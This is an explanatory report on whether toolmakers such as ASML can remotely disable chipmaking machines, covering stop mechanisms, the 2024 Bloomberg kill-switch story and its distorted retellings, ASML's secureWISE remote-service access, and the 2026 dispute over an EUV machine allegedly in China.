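# Remote disablement of installed chipmaking machines

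## How a maker can stop a chipmaking machine it has already sold

Remote disablement means stopping an installed machine without anyone touching it on site. The machines that concern governments most are those that make computer chips on silicon wafers, in factories called fabs. A few companies, known as toolmakers, build most of the advanced ones: ASML in the Netherlands; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States; and Tokyo Electron in Japan. After the sale, a toolmaker keeps sending engineers and parts and updating the software, which gives it some power over a machine it no longer owns.

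The idea became widely known in May 2024, when Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML could switch off its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML, the Dutch trade ministry and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that is the largest buyer of those machines, all declined to comment, according to the version published in the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. "Switch off" can mean at least four things, which differ considerably in how fast they work and how easily an owner can get around them.

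### What a lithography machine does

A lithography machine, which ASML describes as essentially a projection system, prints the pattern of a circuit onto silicon. Light picks up the pattern from a mask, a blueprint four times larger than the pattern on the finished chip. Optics then shrink the image and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this until copies cover the wafer and one layer is complete. A chip takes 100 or more such rounds, and other machines deposit, etch and measure material in between. If lithography stops, half-finished wafers pile up even if the rest of the fab is running well.

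How fine a pattern the machine can print depends heavily on the wavelength of its light. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and only ASML sells them for commercial use. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the standard models print features of 13 nanometres and the newest ones, called high-NA, print features of 8. To produce the light, the machine shoots out droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second, flattens each with one laser pulse and vaporises it with a stronger one, 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026) reports that the machine weighs 180 tons and has 100,000 components, and cites an ASML count of 314 in operation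 worldwide, none in China.

Immersion DUV machines are older and far more common than EUV machines. They use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and sharpen the image by holding a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. Hofman (2023), in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* on ASML's website, counted more than 1,100 shipped. The latest models can process over 6,000 wafers a day, and ASML's *DUV lithography systems* calls them the industry's workhorses. A fab can print finer detail than a single exposure allows by exposing several simpler patterns that interlock to form one layer, a technique called multi-patterning. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, point out that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made "seven-nanometre" chips this way, though the method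 is costly and produces more defective chips. They see no current alternative to ASML's EUV machines for the five-nanometre generation and below.

The most advanced chips need EUV machines for the most intricate layers and DUV machines for the rest. If a maker stopped only the immersion DUV machines in a leading fab, it would therefore also halt production of the fab's newest chips.

### Why the machines keep needing their maker

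Lithography machines drift out of calibration. Gilli and colleagues write that the machines work within tolerances often smaller than an atom, and that small deviations in alignment, temperature or vibration lower the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

Fabs constantly correct for this drift. *Lithographic Apparatus and Device Manufacturing Method* (Padiy and Menchtchikov, 2011), a patent application assigned to ASML, describes software that returns a machine to a fixed baseline about once a day. The machine prints special marks on a few monitor wafers, which a measuring tool reads at intervals. The software calculates how far the machine has drifted and adjusts focus and overlay (how exactly one layer sits on top of another) for the production wafers that follow. Each machine gets only 4 to 12 monitor wafers a week. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced methodology of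 focus control and monitoring on scanner tool*, refined the focus checks on immersion machines and matched several of them to within 2.4 nanometres. The loop in the patent application runs between the machine, the wafers and a measuring tool, so a fab could presumably keep it running without the maker's help for as long as the hardware and software worked.

The hardware is the bigger problem. In an EUV machine, tin debris gradually dulls the collector, the mirror that gathers the light. *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* (Chen), a forum summary of a 2021 ASML conference talk, gives a 10% loss after about 46 days of pulses, which was an improvement. Immersion machines use up their lasers, and parts also break. According to the same summary, EUV machines were available between 75% and 95% of the time in mid-2021, with ASML's full support. In July 2026, the newest high-NA models were available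 84% of the time while ASML worked hard to keep them running, and the year-end target was 90% (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*).

ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support and also trains its customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain the machines. But ASML itself relies on TRUMPF, the German company that supplies the lasers for the EUV light source. TRUMPF trains ASML's staff to carry out over 95% of service actions on their own, and ASML calls TRUMPF for help with harder cases. An owner who hired away every ASML engineer on site would still lack TRUMPF's help with those cases.

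The machines also depend on the maker's software, and an owner cannot easily write a replacement. The technology news site TNW (2024) quotes ASML's website as saying that the company's embedded software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems and has millions of lines of code.

### Four ways to stop an installed machine

A stop command is an instruction sent over a network that makes a machine stop working. The machine must be connected when the command is sent, and the command could take effect within minutes. The maker can normally reverse it with another command or a visit, unless it also erased software or calibration data. An owner who expects a stop command can disconnect the machine beforehand. Otherwise, the owner must restore the software from a clean copy, with help from somebody who knows the system.

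A machine with an expiring licence stops working after a set date unless the maker has supplied a renewal. Many subscription programs for office computers work this way, and some researchers have proposed similar licences for AI chips. The machine needs no connection to stop, and the maker can send the renewal over a network or have an engineer bring it on a storage device. How quickly the maker can stop the machine depends entirely on the licence's term: a weekly licence runs out within days, but a yearly one may take most of a year. The maker can restore the machine by renewing the licence. Disconnecting the machine from the network doesn't prevent the stop, so the owner has to defeat the licence check in the machine's software. That takes specialists, but an owner who has the machine and no deadline has a real chance of succeeding.

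A relocation lock is a device or program that disables a machine when someone moves it, designed so that only the maker can unlock it. A sensor on the machine can trigger the lock without any outside connection, and the machine then will not start at its new site. The owner can try to bypass the lock, or avoid triggering it by leaving the machine where it is. The lock therefore offers some protection against theft and resale, but none against an army that takes over the whole fab.

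TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) quotes ASML's statement, in a company document, that customers cannot relocate its EUV machines without ASML "due to specialized handling procedures". This describes a limit on what customers know how to do, and does not establish that the machines have a relocation lock that switches anything off.

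Withdrawal of support means ending repairs, parts, software updates and advice, so that the machine gradually performs worse or fails. It needs no connection to the machine or special feature in it, but it is slow, and nobody knows exactly how slow. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a 2026 US bill that would restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines in China, cites unnamed experts who think the affected tools would be inoperable within a year. ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would come to a sudden halt, because the engineers who service the machines there are mostly Chinese and would stay, and unauthorised vendors already sell copied parts. It adds that no one understands how the supply of parts would develop. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the think tank CSIS, says only that an abrupt end to servicing would "degrade" the capacity of China's two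 main memory chipmakers.

The maker can resume support at any time, but that does not restore the machine immediately. Engineers have to replace worn parts and recalibrate the rest, which takes more work the longer the machine has gone without support.

### Running by default and stopping by default

A machine runs by default if it keeps going until someone acts to stop it, as a desk lamp does. It stops by default if someone must keep acting to keep it running, as with a locomotive whose driver must keep pressing a pedal.

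If communication breaks down, a stop command never reaches the machine, which helps the owner. An expiring licence helps the maker in the same situation, because the machine stops when it can't receive a renewal. A relocation lock lets the machine run unless it is moved. Withdrawing support sets no end date, but the machine will eventually stop as its mirrors, lasers and pumps wear out, at a time neither side can predict.

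A maker can also use a software update to change a machine that stops on command into one that stops by default. TNW, summarizing the Bloomberg report, writes that ASML could reportedly carry out a shutdown through the software updates that machines need during maintenance. An update that halts the machine as soon as it is installed is a stop command, and an owner can avoid it by refusing updates. Refusing further updates is too late if an earlier one has already set the machine to halt after a certain number of days without contact.

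Stopping by default is the stronger design for a maker worried about seizure, but in peacetime a network outage or a clerical mistake over a renewal would halt the production of a customer who has done nothing wrong. ASML says a machine that is down can cost thousands of euros per minute. At €2,000 a minute, a false stop of one day would cost nearly €3 million. Longer licence terms make such accidents rarer, but they also give a hostile owner more time to use the machine.

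### One unplugged cable, four outcomes

In this hypothetical case, the owner of a fully working EUV machine unplugs its network cable on day zero. Each row of the table covers a machine with only one mechanism for stopping it. In the rows for the stop command, the expiring licence and the relocation lock, the maker still sends engineers and parts, so that each row shows the effect of that mechanism alone. In the row for withdrawal of support, the maker ends all help on day zero.

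| Mechanism | After an hour | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command, not yet sent when the cable comes out | Running | Running | Running |
| Expiring licence with 14 days left | Running | Stopped | Stopped, unless the owner has defeated the check |
| Relocation lock | Running | Running | Running if nobody has moved it, locked if somebody has |
| Withdrawal of support | Running | Probably running at lower output, possibly broken down | Probably stopped or badly degraded, depending on parts |

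The result in the stop command's row changes if the maker acts first. If the command arrives five minutes before the owner reaches the cable, the machine is still stopped an hour later, and unplugging the cable doesn't restart it. Unplugging the cable also alerts the maker, since ASML automatically detects any "loss of connectivity" among its EUV machines, according to the document that TechSpot quotes. The maker would quickly know that something was wrong, but would have no connection left for sending the command.

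The bottom row is the least certain. At the 2021 rate of wear, the collector would have lost roughly 6 or 7% after a month of constant use, which would slow the machine but not stop it. A breakdown is more likely to stop it early. EUV machines have been out of action 5 to 25% of the time even with support, so an owner would need some luck to go a month without a fault, and an unsupported owner may be unable to diagnose the fault or get the part to fix it. The guess for one year depends on how many spares the owner had stored and whether it can strip other machines for more. The unnamed experts in ChinaTalk estimated a year for tools in Chinese fabs, which have no EUV machines. An EUV machine would probably fare worse than an immersion machine because its light source wears so quickly.

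### Capability, authority and willingness

News reports tend to confuse three questions: whether a machine can be stopped (capability), whether anyone has the legal power to order it stopped (authority), and whether that person would give the order and the company would obey (willingness). Bloomberg's sources spoke about capability when they said ASML had told Dutch officials that it could disable the machines. Their account doesn't establish which minister could compel ASML to do so, or whether ASML would halt its biggest customer's production because of a warning that might be false.

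TNW reasons that with millions of lines of code in the machines, it is "not unlikely" that one of those lines contains a kill switch. That may be true, but the fact that software controls a machine does not show that anyone can command it remotely.

Nobody doubts that ASML can withdraw support by keeping its engineers at home. The dispute is over the authority to make it do so. The MATCH Act, a bill that ChinaTalk analyses, would extend that authority by threatening American penalties if allied governments did not impose matching rules within 150 days. The bill's wording leaves unclear whether companies that make replacement lasers for ASML's machines would also have to stop deliveries. Even if the bill passed, the administration might be unwilling to enforce it fully, and ChinaTalk expects only the bare minimum.

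## The 2024 report that machines in Taiwan can be switched off

Most public discussion of ASML's power to stop its machines goes back to one story, which Bloomberg published on 21 May 2024, the day after Taiwan inaugurated a new president, Lai Ching-te. Diederik Baazil, Cagan Koc and Jordan Robertson wrote it with help from four colleagues. Its opening sentence, as published in Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), states that ASML and TSMC "have ways to disable" the world's most sophisticated chipmaking machines if China invades. The South African news site TechCentral reprinted it at length, and Taipei Times (2024) ran a shorter version with nearly the same wording in the relevant passages.

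### Who stood behind each claim

Bloomberg relied on at least four anonymous sources. Two described the American worries, and "two others" described what ASML told the Dutch government. The table is based on the text in TechCentral.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the machines if China invades | Unnamed people, number not given |
| US officials privately raised the danger of an attack with Dutch and Taiwanese officials | Two unnamed people |
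| ASML reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely, when the Dutch government met the company about the threat | Two other unnamed people |
| The Netherlands ran simulations of a possible invasion | The same two who described ASML's assurance |
| The remote shutoff applies to EUV machines | No source given |
| ASML can force a shutoff remotely as part of servicing and updates | Unnamed people, number not given |
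| EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts | Unnamed people, number not given |
| Clients such as TSMC can access their own machines' system under joint service contracts | No source given |

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and ASML declined again when TNW asked the next day. The White House National Security Council and the US departments of defence and commerce did not reply. ASML would have good reason to deny a false story that it could cripple its biggest customer's factories, so the lack of a denial is some evidence that the story is true. That evidence is weak, because companies often refuse to discuss security matters.

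The claim about American concern is the easiest to believe, because US officials were voicing much the same worry in public. Earlier that month, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo told a congressional committee that a Chinese seizure of TSMC would be "absolutely devastating" for the United States, according to Data Center Dynamics.

The story depends mainly on ASML's assurance, which Bloomberg attributed to two people without indicating whether they had attended the meeting or whom they worked for. Even if their account is accurate, it shows only that ASML gave the assurance, not that anyone had demonstrated a shutdown to the officials or had ever tried one on a machine in a working fab. ASML also had some incentive to sound confident, since the Dutch government decides which machines the company may export.

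The two people said the Netherlands ran the simulations to better assess the risks of an invasion. Bloomberg gave no date, participants or results, and did not report that anyone had simulated switching off the machines.

The story covers only EUV machines. ASML had shipped more than 200 of them by then, none to China. The story therefore provides no evidence about the several hundred immersion DUV machines in Chinese fabs, though they may have similar functions.

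The only named person to speak on the subject was TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, whom Bloomberg quoted from an earlier interview with CNN: "Nobody can control TSMC by force." Liu had added that a military invasion would make the company's factory "non-operable". Bloomberg called this a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. It may be, but losing its foreign suppliers would also make the factory non-operable.

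### What the report leaves out

Bloomberg's only description of the method was that EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and that "as part of that" ASML can force a shutoff. This could mean a stop command or an update that halts the machine. It could also mean an expiring licence, although the story gives no evidence of one.

The word "remotely" suggests that the shutdown uses a network at some stage, but Bloomberg did not say when, so it is unclear whether ASML would need a live connection on the day of an invasion.

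It is also unclear whether ASML or anyone else could reverse the shutdown. "Disable" could describe a machine that an engineer can restart the same afternoon or one that has lost its software. The difference matters a great deal to a government planning for a war, and a shutdown ordered on a false alarm would do much more harm if it could not be reversed.

Bloomberg did not report who would take the decision either, and the story contains no standing order, agreed trigger or contract term.

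TSMC's role is especially unclear. Bloomberg wrote in its opening sentence that both companies have "ways" to disable the machines, but every later detail about a remote shutoff concerns ASML. TSMC's staff operate the machines, do some of the routine maintenance and can access the machines' system, so they could presumably stop production without help from the Netherlands. The same access might help them reverse an unwanted shutdown. Bloomberg did not report whether TSMC had agreed to ASML's assurance or knew of it before the story came out.

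### How retellings changed the claim

Other outlets repeated the story within hours, and several strengthened or changed its claims. The most common change was to present an ability as an intention. Bloomberg had written that the companies have ways to disable the machines, but the Bangkok Post version opens with "Plans are in place". Capital Brief's headline was *ASML and TMSC will remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan*. Evertiq went further in *ASML*, reporting that the two companies "will shut their factories down" from anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's sources had described no such commitment, and they were talking about only one type of machine.

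Some outlets also changed who received the assurance. *In case China invades Taiwan*, from heise online, reports that ASML gave it to the US government, and Wccftech's headline, *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines*, has the same error. The likely cause is that Bloomberg's story mentions ASML reassuring "officials" directly after a paragraph about American officials, though the rest of the sentence places the conversation at a meeting with the Dutch government. Readers of the altered versions could easily conclude that the US government had an arrangement with ASML, but Bloomberg's story gives no evidence of one.

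Some coverage also attributed the ability to disable the machines remotely to TSMC. According to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024), TSMC "gave the same assurances" as ASML. South China Morning Post ran Bloomberg's story under the headline *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, although the text does not say that both companies can do this. Two days later, Bloomberg itself summarized its story as saying that both could.

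Later coverage described the kill switch as a physical device. Bloomberg's sources had said that a forced shutoff "would act as a kill switch", which describes an effect. Data Center Dynamics wrote that ASML had reportedly "installed a kill switch" into a machine, and attributed to ASML the simulations that the Netherlands had run. Asia Business Daily's *ASML to Remotely Halt Semiconductor Equipment if China Invades Taiwan* refers to a "remote shutdown device". TNW wrote that ASML could use software updates to trigger the shutdown, which is more specific than Bloomberg's report, where servicing and updates are mentioned together.

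A few retellings misdescribed the machines or the shutdown. Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* restricts the claim to the newest high-NA models, at about €350 million each. Bloomberg was writing about machines that sell for more than €200 million, of which ASML had shipped over 200. Techzine counts only ten to twenty high-NA machines on order. IO+'s *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom* (2024) places the machines in China, where ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines. OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the shutdown an "AI-enabled capability", but nothing in Bloomberg's report supports that.

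All of these articles are based on Bloomberg's report and add no new sources, so a dozen headlines about ASML's kill switch still rest on the two people who described the assurance.

### What officials and ASML have said in public

Talk of disabling TSMC's machines began before Bloomberg published its story. Ni and Li (2024), in *美媒:阿斯麦向荷兰政府保证,有能力远程瘫痪台积电位于台湾地区最先进的极紫外光刻机*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quote a Beijing spokesman, Chen Binhua. On 15 May, six days before Bloomberg's story, Chen denounced American talk of blowing up TSMC and of "remotely paralysing" it. He offered no evidence that such a capability existed.

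Wu Cheng-wen, Taiwan's new technology minister, came closest to officially confirming the story when a lawmaker asked him about it on 23 May. "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done," he replied (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off*, 2024). He said any machinery linked online can be controlled remotely, "including stopping it".

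Wu's answer is less specific than the headline. Days after taking office, he was making a general point about connected machines in any industry. He did not claim to know what ASML had told the Dutch, and he did not say who would control the machines. A chipmaker can use the same technology to run its own fab from a control room, so his answer would be true even if only TSMC could send the command, provided the machine was online.

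ASML spoke about its connection to the machines two years later, in a different dispute. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be in China. ASML denied it. According to an internal ASML presentation described by Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, EUV machines communicate continuously with the company, which can detect abnormal activity. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) likewise reports ASML's position that it can account for every installed machine through remote telemetry, or data that the machines send back automatically.

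This is much better evidence for a connection than anything in the 2024 story, but it concerns monitoring the machines, which doesn't require the ability to stop them.

According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), ASML stressed that its EUV machines are huge, few in number and in need of constant servicing, so nobody could realistically move or run one without its knowledge. If the machines had an expiring licence, ASML could have answered more simply that a stolen machine would soon stop by itself. Neither Gore-Langton nor Tom's Hardware reports that argument. Its absence is only weak evidence against an expiring licence, because ASML might prefer not to advertise one. It is even weaker evidence against a stop command, which would be of little use against thieves who had already disconnected the machine.

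In July 2026 the Dutch trade minister answered a member of parliament's questions about the alleged machine in China, writing that the cabinet does not publicly discuss the content or nature of its contacts with individual companies or other countries (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). The letter is not about remote shutdown. But if ministers follow this rule whatever the facts are, their refusal to comment on the 2024 story is almost no evidence of whether the story is true.

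### Three ways to read the claim

Bloomberg's sources may have meant a built-in switch that ASML designed to deny someone the use of the machine. The phrase "kill switch" supports this reading, and a government worried about an invasion would presumably want something more dependable than improvisation. Luo Guozhao, the founder of a Chinese technology company, told Ni and Li that people in the industry know about remote-control functions in such equipment but keep quiet about them because they harm a company's image. But Luo was speaking about equipment in general and did not claim to have found a switch in an EUV machine. The wording of the story also counts against a dedicated switch, because the sources described the shutoff as part of normal servicing and updates.

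They may instead have meant that ASML would misuse its ordinary service access. An engineer who can diagnose a machine and change its software remotely may also be able to halt it or make it unusable, even without a feature built for that purpose. Luo describes this possibility, saying that manufacturers connect equipment to a network for upgrades and fault diagnosis and could, in an extreme case, use the connection for sabotage. Wu's answer is consistent with this reading, as is Techzine's unsourced comment that the same functionality is used for maintenance and updates. None of this establishes what ASML's engineers can change on a TSMC machine from outside. A customer might let them read data but insist on approving every change.

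The third possibility is that someone loosely described the withdrawal of support as a remote shutdown. Several people with relevant knowledge thought that withdrawing support would be enough on its own to halt production. In October 2022 the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, told lawmakers that TSMC could not continue production without components from around the world, and named ASML among its suppliers. Taiwan News quoted him as saying that even if China owned TSMC, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg". Frans-Paul van der Putten, a China analyst at the Clingendael Institute in the Netherlands, told IO+ that ASML's machines don't function unless ASML maintains them. Evertiq similarly wrote that the technicians would be unlikely to stay through an invasion.

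But withdrawal of support does not fit well with what Bloomberg printed. Its sources said that ASML can "remotely force a shutoff", which describes something the company does to the machine, and they mentioned the need for spare parts separately. If they meant withdrawal of support, then they, or the officials who briefed them, must have merged two different points. That can happen when a technical explanation passes from engineers to executives to civil servants and then to reporters, but nothing in the article suggests that it did.

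The report therefore most likely refers to shutting machines down through ordinary service access, though it may refer to a built-in switch. ASML can also withdraw support, but that is probably a separate matter. The effect of a shutdown through service access is also the easiest to overestimate. If ASML only halted the software, TSMC's engineers might be able to restart the machine with their existing access. Recovering from erased software or calibration data would be much harder, and Bloomberg did not report whether ASML had halting or erasure in mind.

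## What ASML can see and send over its connection to customers' machines

If Bloomberg's sources meant a shutdown through ordinary service access, their claim depends on what that access allows. ASML reaches its customers' machines over secureWISE, a private network that many toolmakers and fabs share. Eduard Gerhardt, a senior system engineer at ASML, explained in his talk *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (2025) that ASML has used the network since 2005 and that it supports all of the company's equipment. He gave the talk that December in California, at the user conference of PDF Solutions, which owns the network.

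According to Gerhardt, the network serves ASML's customer service operations, which have to monitor the machines around the clock. The link dates from 2005, before ASML had sold an EUV machine for production and 14 years before the ban on exporting them to China. ASML evidently did not set it up to stop anyone from using a machine, though it might still be able to use it that way.

### The route from ASML to a machine

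According to PDF Solutions, SecureWISE has two main parts. One is ServiceNet, a worldwide private network that only subscribers can use. The other is a server in each fab that connects ServiceNet to the machines inside. Two layers of encryption protect the traffic. Gerhardt's diagram has the same parts, plus two stretches labelled "last mile", which presumably join ServiceNet to ASML at one end and to the fab at the other. It also has two labels, CDL and SSEE, that the slides don't explain, so there may be another computer along the way.

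Suppose an ASML engineer in Arizona wants to know why a machine in Taiwan is printing slightly out of line. The engineer signs in, and the request travels over ServiceNet to the server in the Taiwanese fab. The server checks the engineer's identity and permissions, and logs each action with its time. The engineer can then download the machine's records or view its screen. To operate the machine through that screen, the engineer also needs an operator's approval.

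PDF Solutions argues that the industry needed a neutral intermediary. Without one, each fab would have had to decide whether to accept each toolmaker's connection, and each toolmaker would have had to make the same decision about each fab. Either side might have refused for fear of viruses, misuse, damage to equipment or injury to staff. A machine operated remotely can injure someone standing next to it, so fabs would have had good reason to require local approval even if no government had worried about an invasion.

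The intermediary, PDF Solutions' secureWISE business, has some power of its own because it maintains the server in the fab and updates its software. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, but PDF Solutions has its headquarters in California, so part of the route runs through a company under American law.

### What ASML can do once it is connected

Gerhardt lists ASML's uses of the link, with a few words on each. Abegglen's (2025) talk for PDF Solutions at the same conference, *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor*, covered the network's functions for toolmakers in general. The last row of the table comes from Abegglen and PDF Solutions, and the others come from Gerhardt.

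| Function | What it allows | Permission needed, beyond the server's normal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Data downloads | Copying files from the machine, on request or on a schedule | None mentioned |
| Web access | Monitoring performance automatically, or using an application | None mentioned |
| Screen viewing | Watching the machine's screen | None mentioned |
| Screen control | Operating the machine through its screen | "Upon operator approval" |
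| Commands | Sending "authorized commands" to the equipment | Authorisation, but Gerhardt does not specify whose |
| File transfers to the machine | Delivering updates to its operating system or applications | A virus scan; neither source specifies who installs the update |

Most of these functions let ASML read information from the machine. The amount of data from ASML's machines has tripled in ten years, according to Gerhardt, which works out at about 12% a year. ASML uses the data to find faults, predict which parts will fail and improve the yield.

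Commands are the part of the connection most relevant to remote disablement, but the slides cover them in the least detail. Abegglen describes a function for running "whitelisted" commands, meaning that the system accepts only commands on an approved list. This is probably the function Gerhardt had in mind. The list could contain only harmless commands, such as a request for a status report, or it could include a command to halt the machine. It would provide far more information about the supposed kill switch than all the press coverage of 2024 did, but neither speaker gave any examples from it.

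Software updates are the other possible way to stop a machine, and some retellings of Bloomberg's story describe this method. Gerhardt mentions "software patches and upgrades" on a slide about the uses of machine data, but not in the list of what ASML does over the link, so the slides don't establish that ASML delivers patches over it. ASML very likely can, because PDF Solutions and Abegglen both describe sending updates to equipment as a normal use of the network.

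An update still has to be installed after it is delivered. A fab that runs day and night would probably not want a machine to restart without warning, so the two companies presumably agree on a time, which would let the fab refuse or delay the update. The virus scan looks for malicious code from outsiders, so it would probably not stop a genuine ASML update that halted the machine.

Abegglen also separates permanent connections, which carry scheduled and automatic data transfers, from "episodic" ones, which carry screen control, commands and software updates. Somebody opens an episodic session for a particular job, usually to solve a problem. If ASML's arrangement with its customers follows this pattern, the company monitors the machines all the time but can act on them only during such sessions. To stop every EUV machine in Taiwan, ASML would then have to open a session with each one or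 have arranged something beforehand.

### Where the fab can refuse

A fab can refuse to connect at all. Abegglen spent much of the talk arguing against people who believe that remote access is unsafe, that their security policies forbid it, or that only "a few privileged" toolmakers should have it, and called this a dogma that had survived for more than 20 years. Abegglen was promoting a product and had a reason to make the objectors sound old-fashioned, but would hardly have needed the argument if every fab had already given every toolmaker access.

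Fabs that do connect can decide which toolmakers to admit and what each may do. Intel, for instance, is adopting secureWISE at its sites worldwide. Abegglen's slides offer basic, standard and advanced packages to equipment suppliers that want remote connectivity at Intel. PDF Solutions lists "centralized access control" among the benefits for fabs, which suggests that the fab sets the permissions on its server. A service contract could still require the fab to leave some access open, and ASML's contracts with TSMC are not public.

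During remote work, an operator at the fab can also decline a request for screen control. The fab has a record of other actions because secureWISE can log, capture and replay sessions. A recording wouldn't stop a harmful command, but it would let the fab find out which account had sent it. ASML therefore couldn't expect to halt a customer's machine secretly and pass it off as a breakdown. Being found out would matter a great deal to ASML because it has so few customers for its most expensive machines.

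SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, publishes standards for this kind of security, and Abegglen presents secureWISE as a tool for complying with three of them, E187, E188 and E191. The older GEM and EDA standards for communicating with fab equipment "were never built with security in mind", according to PDF Solutions' *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges through Robust Industry Standards and Globally Secure Frameworks*. PDF Solutions is concerned here with intruders and viruses, as it is when it claims that the network has gone more than 20 years without a breach. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't show what a toolmaker with valid permissions could do to its own customer.

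### How far the network reaches

ASML is one of many companies with this kind of access. In February 2025, PDF Solutions agreed to buy the secureWISE network for $130 million and announced that more than 100 equipment vendors used it to "connect and control" their tools in over 190 fabs (PDF Solutions, 2025). By December, Abegglen was citing more than 300 manufacturing locations, and PDF Solutions has since claimed over 300 fabs and tens of thousands of tools.

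All these figures come from the network's owner, PDF Solutions, and they don't fit together well. In the same February announcement, the company said secureWISE was already installed in over 90% of the fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers, the size chipmakers use for all advanced chips. A 20-year-old network that was already in nearly all of these fabs probably did not grow by more than half in ten months. PDF Solutions more likely changed what it counts, perhaps by including plants that package and test finished chips.

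The data figures have a similar problem. The announcement put the traffic at "multiple petabytes" a year, while Abegglen claimed an "exabyte-scale" total. An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, so even at 10 petabytes a year the network would have taken a century to carry that much.

The rough picture is still believable. If close to 90% of 300-millimetre fabs have the network, most fabs with EUV machines probably do too. But PDF Solutions gives no breakdown by country or customer, and Gerhardt's statement that the network supports all of ASML's equipment does not mean every ASML machine is connected to it.

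PDF Solutions doesn't name the 100 vendors in its announcement either. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron are obvious candidates, but we can't tell from the number alone whether any of them uses secureWISE, or what they can do on their customers' machines if they do. The number does show that remote access is an ordinary part of selling chipmaking equipment. An advanced fab needs machines from several toolmakers, and a long enough stoppage at almost any step would hold up the rest. ASML's link is not unusual in itself, but it attracts attention because nobody else sells EUV machines.

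### The 2026 dispute over a machine in China

ASML's connection to its machines became evidence in June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that one of its EUV machines might be in China. Accounts differ on how sure he was. *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* (Loizos, 2026) describes a concern that a machine may have ended up there, while Gore-Langton writes that Washington "believed" one could be operating there.

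Other senior officials made a narrower claim to Bloomberg, saying they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related components and equipment for transporting EUV machines to China. They refused to show this evidence, and the commerce department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any proof of a complete machine. *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, published in The Economist in July, reports that ASML repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. Some people who had heard the government's case told The Economist that the allegation was "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

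ASML denied both versions. In an emailed statement quoted by Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, the company said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". That wording would not cover a part that fits both EUV machines and older ones. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Loizos that 80% of the EUV machine already existed from earlier work, so EUV and older machines may well share parts. The officials and ASML could then both be describing the same shipments accurately, although nobody has shown that this happened.

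The Dutch government gave the accusation little support. On 23 June Hoogeveen, a member of parliament for the JA21 party, put eight questions to the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who answered on 10 July. He wrote that the authorities act on possible breaches of export controls when there is reason to, and that there was no reason to at the time. He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence, and he declined to assess ASML's denial. When Hoogeveen asked whether Dutch export controls should be kept free of unproven allegations and foreign pressure, he answered with a plain yes.

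A week earlier Sjoerdsma had told The Economist that his government was not investigating the allegation. This is some evidence in ASML's favour, because the Dutch authorities license its exports and would presumably look into a credible lead.

### How ASML keeps track of its EUV machines

ASML's main defence was to tell American officials that it had made 340 EUV machines and knew the exact location of each, according to The Economist. An internal presentation, *No indication of any ASML EUV System in China*, breaks the total down into 314 machines in operation and 26 retired ones, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg.

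ASML's statements about "loss of connectivity" and relocation come from the same presentation, which TechSpot quotes and Tom's Hardware paraphrases. ASML wrote the presentation to defend itself, and it reached the public only through the press. But ASML has also taken much the same position publicly. About six weeks before the dispute became public, Fouquet told Loizos that every machine ASML had shipped was either in use by a customer that ASML monitors, or dismantled and returned.

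ASML's account of the machines in operation is probably accurate. TSMC, Samsung and Intel know whether their own machines are connected, so it would have been risky for ASML to exaggerate.

The live connection is only part of the tracking. The 26 retired machines presumably no longer send anything, so for those ASML must rely on its records and on having taken them back. If a machine lost its connection, ASML would learn only that it had stopped reporting, not where it was, and would have to ask the customer or send somebody to look. Theft is very unlikely because the machines are so large that moving one normally takes several aircraft.

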